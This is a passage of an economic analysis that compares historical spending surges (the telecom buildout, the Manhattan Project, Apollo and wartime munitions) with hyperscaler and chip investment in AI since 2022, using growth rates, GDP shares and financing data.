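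There was still a glut. Extra fibers cost little, but that can't justify twenty companies each digging its own trench into the same city. Much of the fiber sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other new uses took up a large part of it in the early 2010s. Odlyzko's measurements are better evidence of the builders' mistake than the 2.7% figure, because they bear directly on the forecast behind the spending.

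### How quickly spending fell

Technology shares peaked in March 2000, but telecom spending stayed near its high for all of 2001. Most of the fall came in 2002, when spending dropped 42% in the official survey and 35% in Brogan's series. Wired carriers cut their spending by 56% that year, from $73.8 billion to $32.7 billion.

The cuts were deepest among the newest companies. Spending by competitors to the local phone companies fell nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002, while wireless carriers, which were still gaining customers, spent only 18% less in 2003 than in 2000. Businesses' total IT spending recovered much sooner than telecom spending. It fell 17% in 2001, held steady in 2002 and rose 15.5% in 2003, to within 4% of its level at the end of 2000.

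The telecom collapse was smaller in percentage terms than the railway collapses, but telecom spending never recovered as American railroad spending did. Telecom and cable companies spent $57 billion in 2003, $78 billion in 2014 and $80 billion in 2018, which was a third below the 2000 peak before adjusting for inflation. As a share of GDP, their spending fell from 1.2% to 0.5% by 2003 and 0.4% by 2018. Internet traffic grew enormously, but companies could carry much of it on fiber they had already laid, using equipment that kept improving. A lasting ceiling like Davidson's, set at telecom's peak share of GDP, would have overestimated 2018 spending by a factor of three.

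## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and wartime production

Governments have funded much faster surges than the telecom buildout. Spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew at an instantaneous rate of roughly 150% a year from 1942 to 1944, and American munitions output grew at 83% from 1940 to 1944. Telecom spending grew at 19%. Neither wartime rate applies easily to an industry that is already large, because the bomb project started from almost nothing and munitions makers took factories, workers and metal from the rest of the economy.

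### The Manhattan Project year by year

Working out the project's annual spending means combining totals for different dates. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only $15 million in the three years before September 1942, and $1.83 billion in all by August 1945, with 51% of that falling in 1944. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), the general who ran the project reports $1.49 billion spent by the end of March 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of that year. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison written for Congress, gives $2.2 billion to the end of 1946. Together they imply roughly this:

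| Year | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billion) | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Only the 1944 figure is close to exact. The 1942 figure assumes that spending in the last four months of the year matched the rate in the budget that officials proposed in mid-1942, about $84 million for twelve months. The split between 1943 and 1945 assumes spending of about $75 million a month in early 1945, midway between the $100 million a month of mid-1944 and the roughly $50 million a month of spring and summer 1945.

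Ord and Stine both put the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4% of GDP. Stine dates that peak to 1946, which must be a mistake, since the project spent only about $0.3 billion that year. Higher percentages usually come from dividing the project's whole cost by one year's GDP. If the peak year's $0.93 billion was 0.4% of GDP, then the full $2.2 billion was just under 1%, which explains the 0.9% that Tunguz lists in *Just how much are we spending on AI* beside single-year figures for other projects. Cotra puts the total at 1.7% of a year's GDP, nearly twice what these costs support.

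### Apollo was about half of NASA

The table compares NASA's appropriations for Apollo, its program to land people on the Moon, with the agency's total spending, which also covered many other programs. The Apollo appropriations add up to the $19.4 billion total in Stine's report. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1966 began in July 1965.

| Fiscal year | Apollo ($ billion) | All of NASA ($ billion) |
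|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| 1961 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| 1962 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 1963 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 1964 | 2.27 | 4.2 |
| 1965 | 2.61 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 2.97 | 5.9 |
| 1967 | 2.92 | 5.4 |
| 1968 | 2.56 | 4.7 |
| 1969 | 2.03 | 4.3 |
| 1970 | 1.69 | 3.8 |
| 1971 | 0.91 | 3.4 |
| 1972 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| 1973 | 0.08 | 3.3 |

Forecasters' figures for Apollo's peak differ mostly because some cover only Apollo and others cover all of NASA. Stine puts Apollo at 0.4% of GDP in 1966, and Aschenbrenner uses the same figure. NASA as a whole spent twice as much that year, or about 0.8% of GDP, which is the figure Berg and Ho give. Cotra's figure of 0.9% a year is higher than NASA's total share in any year.

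Stine's own figure for NASA's total funding in 1966 is lower, at $4.5 billion, probably because it leaves out construction and staff. Lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022) also gives $5.9 billion, or 4.41% of the federal budget.

What counts as Apollo spending is also uncertain. Stine notes that another NASA account puts the cost at $25.4 billion without explaining how, and a later reconstruction by the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts it at $25.8 billion. If the extra third was spread evenly over the years, Apollo's peak share would be about 0.5%.

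The five measures for the two projects and for NASA are:

| Measure | Manhattan Project, 1942–44 | Apollo, 1962–66 | NASA, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | about 600% | 286% | 103% |
| Average growth from start to peak (instantaneous) | about 150% | 73% | 45% |
| The same as annual growth | about 350% | 108% | 57% |
| Ramp duration | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
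| Fall after the peak | about two-thirds in 2 years | 97% in 7 years | 43% in 5 years |

Apollo's growth rate depends heavily on the starting year, because the program received only $1 million in fiscal 1961 and $160 million in 1962. Its average instantaneous growth rate is 160% measured from 1961, 73% from 1962, 52% from 1963 and 13% from 1964, when Apollo already had three-quarters of its peak budget. NASA's 45% rate depends less on the starting year because the agency already had other programs, so it is the better guide to how fast a large research agency can expand.

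### From promise to money

Neither project received substantial funding when its technology first looked promising. In the table, Apollo's promise dates from Sputnik, the first satellite, and its funding is full once the budget passed three-quarters of its peak. For the bomb, full funding means the first commitment to build industrial plants.

| | Atomic bomb | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific promise | January 1939 (news of fission) | October 1957 (Sputnik) |
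| Official recognition | October 1941 | May 1961 |
| Full funding | December 1942 | Fiscal 1964 |
| Peak spending | Mid-1944 | Fiscal 1966 |

For the atomic bomb, the longest delay came before the government recognized its promise. Within weeks of the news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, physicists saw that it might lead to a chain reaction, and by April 1939 the *New York Times* was discussing large fission explosions. President Roosevelt received a warning letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard that October and set up a committee. Its first report led to a $6,000 grant in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history.

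The president therefore knew about the idea for two years before the government spent much on it. He changed his mind because of a credible estimate that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. British scientists had reached that conclusion in a 1941 report, but the head of the American committee filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Ord recounts how Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied and took the findings directly to leading American physicists.

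Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, presented the British case to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to move quickly on research but to come back before starting production. In January 1942 Roosevelt sent Bush a note, which the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes as the tentative go-ahead for the bomb. The Army took over construction that summer. *The Manhattan Project* dates Roosevelt's approval of $500 million to late December 1942, fourteen months after the meeting with Bush. Spending peaked about a year and a half after the approval.

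Apollo moved more slowly. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space and President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing. The program's annual budget passed three-quarters of its peak level in the fiscal year that began in July 1963, two years after Kennedy's proposal, and peaked two years after that.

These cases suggest that a model with a recognition switch should include a delay of one to two years between official recognition and full funding, even when the government is in a hurry. British railways had a similar delay between investors' enthusiasm and heavy construction. Roosevelt's 1939 committee could easily be mistaken for official recognition, and a forecaster who made that mistake would have expected the surge two years too soon.

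Forecasters who study only the Manhattan Project are also relying on an unrepresentative case. All five major powers that Ord studies recognized that a bomb might be possible, but only the United States spent heavily on one during the war. Germany and Britain made moderate commitments early, Japan's program grew to about 100 researchers, and the Soviet program had about 20 scientists in 1943. Ord argues that governments hesitated because nobody knew how much a bomb would cost, and a government that spent too little would have nothing to show for it. The Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima resolved that uncertainty.

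### Why the first years grew so fast

The Manhattan Project went from laboratory research to heavy construction within months. About two-thirds of the money went into building facilities. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated bomb-grade uranium from ordinary uranium, accounted for 60% of total spending, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%. Spending grew from a tiny base of a few university experiments, and the next step happened to require some of the largest factories in the world.

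Early budgets also rested on estimates that were far too low. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The three separation plants had cost about $1 billion by the end of 1945. Stine cites an original estimate of $148 million for the whole project, about a fifteenth of the final cost. Groves told the secretary of war that the work was so unprecedented that even reasonable estimates had been impossible in advance. Much of the growth in spending therefore came from discovering what the goal would cost rather than from a chosen rate of expansion.

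A widely copied chart of monthly spending makes early growth harder to measure. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the chart's first bar, for August 1942, includes everything spent before then. Reading that bar as one month's spending would make the surge's starting level several times too high.

The government's general research effort grew just as quickly. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, study the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency Bush led. OSRD and its predecessor had a budget of $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. That is a 23-fold increase in two years, about the same multiple as the Manhattan Project achieved between 1942 and 1944. It then leveled off. OSRD spent a little over $536 million in its whole existence, which leaves an average of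 about $116 million for each of its last three years. (Part of the reason is that the Army took over the atomic research in 1943.)

### Munitions in five countries

Munitions are a better test of how fast a large industry can grow, because several countries were already making them in quantity when the war began. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the US War Production Board, estimated the main countries' output of weapons and ammunition. The figures below are in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices, so they exclude wartime inflation.

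| Country | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Average growth (instantaneous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 83% |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 45% |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 29% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 29% |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 26% |

These rates are close to the ones Davidson used. Output grew fastest in the two countries that produced the least in 1940 and slowest in the country that produced the most. The United States made a quarter as many munitions as Germany in 1940 despite having a much larger economy, so it started from a small base and had a lot of industry it could convert to war production.

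American growth slowed as output increased. By 1942 American factories were making as much as Germany and the Soviet Union combined. Over the next two years their output grew at an average of 37%, well within the range of the other countries, and in 1944 it grew only 11%. The yearly figures support Davidson's decision to give the American rate little weight. But they also show that an industry already making $20 billion of goods a year could nearly double its output in a year if a government devoted the whole economy to it.

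Total defense spending, which includes soldiers' pay, food and transport, followed a similar path. *U.S. Defense Spending*, a compilation of budget data, puts it at $1.7 billion in 1940, $25.7 billion in 1942 and $83 billion in 1945, an average instantaneous growth rate of 78% a year. Spending peaked at 37.8% of GDP in 1944. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* (2020) gives more than 40% for 1943 and 1944, probably because it uses calendar years and the broader definitions of the national accounts.

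### Converting factories, and what ran short

American munitions output rose 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, while the economy grew by about 75% after inflation. Most of the growth in munitions therefore came from moving resources out of other uses or putting idle ones to work. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940. The government stopped production of civilian cars in February 1942, and carmakers switched to trucks, tanks, guns and aircraft engines.

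Converting existing factories saves time because the buildings, managers, trained workers and many of the suppliers are already in place. A carmaker still needed new tooling for each weapon, but it could begin production as soon as the tools arrived. Production took longer to grow where no suitable factories existed. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach its target of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Making aluminum, explosives and synthetic rubber also required many new plants, and the government paid for most of them.

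A country can convert its car industry only once, so conversion gives a few years of very fast growth and then ends. After that, output can grow only as fast as companies build factories and find workers. Chip factories can't be converted from other uses, so Davidson's discount for them removes the largest source of fast wartime growth.

Machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts, ran short first. Every arms maker needed them at once, and machine tool builders needed them to expand their own production. American machine tool output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, a continuously compounded growth rate of over 60% a year. It then fell while munitions output was still rising, because factories had most of the equipment they needed. An industry that supplies production equipment can thus have a shorter surge than the industry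 it serves.

Metals were the next constraint. Military orders in 1942 exceeded what the country could make, and contractors with high priority ratings competed for the same steel. Economists at the War Production Board showed that the plans for 1943 were impossible, and the armed forces reduced them. The Board then introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each government agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminum every quarter to divide among its contractors.

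By 1944 many of the shortages were in parts and workers. *War Production in 1944*, an American government report, treats engines, electric motors, bearings and valves as separate supply problems, and discusses longer workweeks, absenteeism, labor turnover and recruitment for the most urgent programs. By 1943 Britain had already moved so many people into the forces and war industry that its munitions output stopped growing.

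Money was not the limit in any of these cases, so munitions are useful for testing Davidson's assumption that production, not finance, restrains spending once AI's promise is recognized. Even with nearly unlimited orders and control over the civilian economy, the countries that began with large munitions industries increased their output by under 30% a year.

### One buyer, first claim and a fixed goal

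A single customer, the government, placed the orders for the bomb project, Apollo and munitions. It didn't have to persuade thousands of savers to subscribe, as the railway promoters did, or wait for manufacturers to rebuild their factories around a new product, as the electric utilities did. Congress barely reviewed the spending on the bomb. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that the money had come from general appropriations for Army engineers and for speeding up production, and that he and others had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee only in closed sessions and in general terms. Stine reports that congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check in February 1944.

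Money alone would not have bought much in 1943, when other war programs needed the same steel and electricians. The bomb project received the top priority rating, AA-1, in September 1942, the month Groves took charge. A whole volume of the official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, is about priorities and speeding up deliveries.

Giving a program first claim on materials works best when the program is small. Ord calculates that the bomb cost as much as nine days of American war spending, so the government could put it ahead of everything else without much effect on the rest of the war effort. The government could not do the same for munitions as a whole, because munitions makers were mostly competing with each other. That is why it had to move from priority ratings to fixed quotas.

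The bomb project also drew on existing organizations with years of building experience, even though its spending started from almost nothing. Norris (2008) points out in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* that Groves had overseen more than $8 billion of Army construction between 1940 and 1942, four times the cost of the bomb. DuPont, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the main plants.

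Groves's one goal was a usable bomb before the war ended, and he accepted a great deal of waste to achieve it. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so the project paid for three ways of separating uranium and one of producing plutonium, and all four contributed. It also built factories before the research was finished. Norris describes a plant that had just installed machines for one part of the uranium process when Groves chose a better design and had them all torn out. Overlapping research and construction saved time during the war, but later Pentagon programs that tried it wasted billions of dollars on defective planes, missiles and tanks.

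Even so, money could not get the project all the workers it needed. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but Ord estimates that some 500,000 worked on it at some point, for a total of about 220,000 years of work. The average worker stayed for only about five months, which Ord attributes to bad conditions. Scientists were even scarcer. Only 8% of the money went to research and the Los Alamos laboratory, and no wartime budget could have produced many more first-rate physicists by 1945.

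### Why the spending fell

The end of the war cut the bomb project's budget more than the completion of its factories did. Construction was nearly over by April 1945, but for the fiscal year starting that July, Groves still expected to spend $195 million on construction and $697 million on operations. The total of $892 million would have been close to the 1944 peak. Japan surrendered in August, and spending over the rest of 1945 averaged about $34 million a month, less than half of what Groves had planned.

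Total defense spending fell 85% in two years, from $83 billion in 1945 to $12.8 billion in 1947. Of the private surges in the earlier cases, only the American railroads after 1893 fell so far so fast. Defense spending collapsed because the government was the only customer and no longer needed what it had been buying.

Apollo's budget began to fall before the first Moon landing. Appropriations dropped 32% between fiscal 1966 and fiscal 1969, which ended just before the landing in July. By then NASA had paid for most of the rockets, spacecraft and launch facilities. The war in Vietnam and new social programs were also competing for federal money, and public alarm about Soviet space flight had faded. After the landing, NASA canceled the last three planned missions. By 1971 NASA's total budget had fallen 43%, but it then held steady at more than four times its 1961 level, even as Apollo shut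 down.

In all these cases, a fixed goal helped the government spend quickly and also gave it a reason to stop. Davidson's model has no such stopping point. The American research budgets of the Cold War fit it better, because the rivalry with the Soviet Union had no obvious end.

### Research after the war, and when the wartime model applies

Federal research spending grew more slowly after the war but for much longer. The defense figures Davidson collected rise 15% a year for twelve years, compared with 157% a year over two years for OSRD. His figure for space research is 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but that period includes a burst of faster growth. NASA's spending rose about 15-fold in the last six of those years. If space research as a whole kept pace with NASA, it had grown only fivefold in the six years before, or about 27% a year. For a large research budget that has to keep growing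 for a decade, 15% is the more relevant precedent, because the OSRD rate describes the founding of an agency.

People who call for a new crash program usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, finds that someone demands a new one almost every week, for causes such as cancer and solar power, and objects to treating the project as a general model for applied science. Norris is also cautious, because the project solved a mainly engineering problem using sound but untested theories. He thinks climate change has technical parts that might suit the same approach, but also social and political parts that don't.

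Gross and Sampat think the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is often a better comparison than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project pursued one weapon, while OSRD placed over 2,500 contracts for work on radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria and dozens of other problems. Only about 100 of those contracts concerned fission. OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research instead of hiring scientists itself, which was radical at the time. As the war went on, it put more of its money into development and getting new equipment into use.

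Gross and Sampat argue that the OSRD model suits acute crises, in which losses will grow rapidly unless someone contains the problem quickly, and which need many different kinds of research at once. Their main example is covid-19. The American government concentrated on vaccines and succeeded, but they think a single agency with a broader portfolio might have done better. Climate change also calls for many kinds of research, as OSRD's task did, though they see important differences between the two.

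Their largest reservation is that the United States now has the research system it lacked in 1940. The federal government then gave little money to outside researchers except in agriculture, and Bush could recruit the country's leading scientists through a few committee members' personal contacts. Today, research capacity is spread across many agencies, universities and companies, some of which OSRD helped to create. This difference also limits OSRD as a precedent for growth, because its budget could multiply 23-fold in two years thanks to the availability of scientists who had never worked for the government. A field that already employs most of the people able to do its research can't grow that fast, even in a crisis.

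## AI spending since 2022

AI spending was about 0.6% of US GDP when its surge began, close to telecom spending's share in 1996, and has since grown almost three times as fast as telecom spending did after 1996. Most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call these companies *hyperscalers* because they build most of the largest data centers, but the list varies between forecasts.

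### What five companies have spent

Wachter and Wachter compiled the five companies' capital expenditure, in billions of dollars, mostly from company reports. The 2026 figures are mainly the companies' forecasts from earlier this year, and the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
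| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

AI spending was flat in 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and is forecast to rise 98% in 2026. It has so far grown faster as it got larger, whereas American munitions output and British railway spending both grew more slowly as they got larger.

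The companies have since raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four largest, leaving out Oracle. In January, these four planned to spend a total of at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle to the middle of the October range gives about $795 billion for all five.

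| Measure | Five companies, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | about 100% (2026) |
| Average growth from start to latest year (instantaneous) | 56% |
| The same as annual growth | 74% |
| Ramp duration | 3 years so far |
| Highest share of US GDP | 2.5% so far |
| Fall after the peak | none yet |

The average instantaneous rate is 41% if the surge starts in 2022 and 63% if it starts in 2024. The best starting year is 2023, the last before spending took off. The growth figure for 2026 is approximate because it compares Microsoft's spending in the year to June 2025 with calendar 2026, which exaggerates the increase. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites another count, by Visible Alpha, a service that compiles analysts' forecasts. In that count, spending on technology infrastructure rises 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026.

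### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

By late October, none of the four largest companies had given a spending figure for 2027, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion that year, which would be 37% growth.

Other forecasts are mostly higher. The Chinese news report *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects several from banks and research firms. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that covers ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as well as the five American companies.

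| Forecaster | Spending counted | 2027 ($ billion) | Annual growth | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entext | hyperscalers | – | about 25% | 22% |
| Wachter and Wachter | five US companies | 1,090 | 44% | 37% |
| Goldman Sachs | hyperscalers | 1,200 | 50% | 41% |
| Visible Alpha consensus | technology infrastructure | 1,200 | 52% | 42% |
| TrendForce | nine US and Chinese companies | over 1,500 | 60% | 47% |
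| JPMorgan | AI-related | 1,400 | nearly 100% | up to 69% |

The forecasters 文 cites expect spending growth to slow sharply in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by 12%, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to be almost flat by early 2028. It also estimates that new data centers will cost $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. If that estimate covers the same spending as its 2027 forecast, JPMorgan is predicting a five-year plateau.

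These forecasts are better evidence that growth will slow than of when the slowdown will start. TrendForce had already raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, and the companies' spending plans for 2026 grew by about $90 billion between January and October.

### The share of GDP

Three series show AI spending rising as a share of US GDP. Slok uses hyperscalers' total capital spending, as do Wachter and Wachter. An estimate by the economist Jens Nordvig, reported by Advisor Perspectives, covers only AI data centers and is based on Nvidia's revenue.

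| Year | Five companies (Wachter and Wachter) | Hyperscalers (Slok) | AI data centers (Nordvig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 0.3% | – |
| 2022 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 0.8% | – | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% | – | – |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 3.1% | – |

AI spending therefore passed telecom's 1.2% peak in 2025 or 2026. Slok also compares it with American housing construction, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005. Housing is still the larger boom by that measure, but its share rose by at most 0.5 percentage points a year, while the hyperscalers' share is rising by about 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027.

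According to Slok, the consensus among analysts is that spending will stay at roughly 3% of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029. At a constant share of GDP, spending grows only as fast as the economy, perhaps 3% to 5% a year in current dollars. A modeler who adopts this consensus assumes a ceiling like Davidson's, at 3% of US GDP or about 0.75% of world GDP, and assumes that spending reaches it in 2027.

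All these shares are worldwide spending divided by US GDP. Wachter and Wachter also assume that US GDP grows only 3% a year in current dollars, so their later shares are slightly too high if it grows faster.

### AI, prices and imports

The five companies' totals include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to its cloud division, and some of that went to ordinary cloud services. Removing the non-AI spending would make AI's growth look faster, because most of that spending predates the surge. Nordvig's estimate for AI data centers rises from 0.3% to 1.3% of GDP in two years, which is growth of 73% a year even as a share of GDP.

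The totals also miss many buyers. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller companies that rent out AI computing spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Nvidia's sales suggest that spending by such buyers is growing faster than spending by hyperscalers. In the quarter ending in October, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 70%.

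Higher prices account for some of the growth. In EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce attributes part of the expected increase in budgets to more expensive components, which raise the price of a rack of servers. A rough check of Nvidia's accounts suggests that a wider markup explains little of the past year's growth. Nvidia reports that revenue rose 103% in the year to October 2026, while its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%. This implies that production costs rose about 92%, though part of that increase may reflect higher prices from Nvidia's suppliers.

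Some of the money buys buildings and power equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. A company that builds data centers ahead of its chip deliveries can raise its capital spending a year or more before it adds any computing power.

Imports affect how the surge changes the American economy. Between 2023 and 2025, Nordvig's estimate of AI data-center spending rose by 1% of GDP, while net imports of information technology rose by almost 0.5% of GDP. Official figures show business investment in information technology rising by only 0.4% of GDP. Justin Fox, in the Advisor Perspectives article, thinks the official investment figures are lower because they exclude imported equipment. This is doubtful, since the accounts normally count imported machines as investment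 and subtract imports separately to get GDP. AI spending may instead have replaced other technology purchases, a possibility Fox also mentions, and some of it took place abroad.

A large part of the spending pays for production in Asia. That may be why Capital Economics expects a 10% fall in AI investment in 2028 to reduce US growth by only 0.1 percentage points and to affect Asian economies more. Where the chips come from doesn't matter for a forecast of AI's progress.

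### Chip production and Davidson's 22%

Davidson's 22% estimate is for chip production. Since 2022, hyperscalers' capital spending and Nvidia's data-center revenue have grown much faster than the chip industry as a whole.

| Measure | Period | Increase ($ billion) | Average growth (instantaneous) | Latest year (instantaneous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | 2022–2025 | 574 to about 790 | 11% | 23% |
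| TSMC revenue | 2022–2026 | 76 to about 176 | 21% | 36% |
| Five hyperscalers' capital spending | 2022–2026 | 155 to 795 | 41% | about 70% |
| Nvidia data-center revenue, one quarter | October 2022–October 2026 | 3.8 to 107.6 | 83% | 74% |

The TSMC total for 2026 uses the company's forecast of about 44% growth in dollar revenue, given on its October call with investors (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's average growth of 21%, which is close to Davidson's estimate, includes a fall in 2023. The average from 2023 to 2026 is 31%. Davidson would have been surprised by growth above 40%, and the 36% for 2026 is close to that.

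Physical output has probably grown more slowly than revenue. 金融界's *台积电三季度业绩超预期创新高，魏哲家称全年美元营收预计增长约44%* (2026) gives TSMC's third-quarter growth from a year earlier, in Taiwanese dollars, as 50.9% for revenue and 68.7% for profit. Total costs, including taxes, therefore rose about 36%. Revenue could have grown faster than costs because of higher prices, a shift toward more advanced chips or more efficient factories, but only higher prices would mean that revenue overstates the growth in output.

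Nvidia could grow so much faster than its main manufacturer partly because AI took over capacity that used to make other things. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounted for 41% of TSMC's revenue in 2022 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026. That shift can't continue for long. If the category took the whole company's output, its sales would rise by only another 47% without new factories. (The category also includes ordinary processors, which AI chips could displace in turn.)

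Davidson doubted growth above 40%, and has been right about the chip industry but not about AI chips. Europe 2031's forecast puts current growth in AI computing capacity at 2.2 times a year, an instantaneous rate of 79%. Subtracting Davidson's 23% for better chips leaves about 56% for growth in spending. Applying the 22% estimate to AI chips from 2023 would have given a figure far too low, because that estimate leaves out the early period when AI chips take production capacity from other products.

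Total capital spending is a poor test of the 22% for the same reason. It also includes buildings, warehouses and price increases, and companies can raise it by paying for things they will receive later.

TSMC's investment plans are a better guide to how fast chip production can grow. The company is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion, which would be growth of 19% to 37%. But new capacity takes time to arrive. TSMC expects the Tainan factory it has just added to its plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

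Nvidia's forecast also suggests that growth will slow soon. The company expects revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, up 12% from the quarter before. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Companies tend to forecast cautiously, so one forecast is weak evidence. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it evidently still expects to sell many more chips.

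### Cash, revenue and debt

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the surge mostly from their own profits, and that source is running out. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts Amazon's at negative $42.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

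Revenue is growing, but more slowly than spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's rose 48%. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But cloud services bring in only part of these companies' revenue. Meta, which has no large cloud business, increased its total revenue by 26% and its capital spending by 80%.

Further growth therefore depends more on outside money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues will more than double to over $305 billion in 2026. That equals about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings and 38% of the five companies' planned capital spending. JPMorgan, which counts differently, expects AI companies to raise $368 billion from such bonds in 2026 and $450 billion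 in 2027. It thinks the bond market is close to its limit and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, most of it from companies' own cash flow.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, resembles the vendor finance of the 1990s. The Bank also thinks the demand for capital may be pushing up global interest rates, which would make later borrowing more expensive.

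Bonds are only a small part of what the companies have promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives the Bank's total as slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and agreements to buy equipment. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Such commitments could keep spending high for a while after enthusiasm fades, much as half-built lines kept British railway spending high. They could also make the eventual fall harder on suppliers and lenders if a buyer can't pay.

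### Has recognition already happened?

Davidson assumes by default that AI's promise is recognized once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. That threshold is hard to measure, so a forecaster has to judge from what companies and investors do whether the promise has been recognized.

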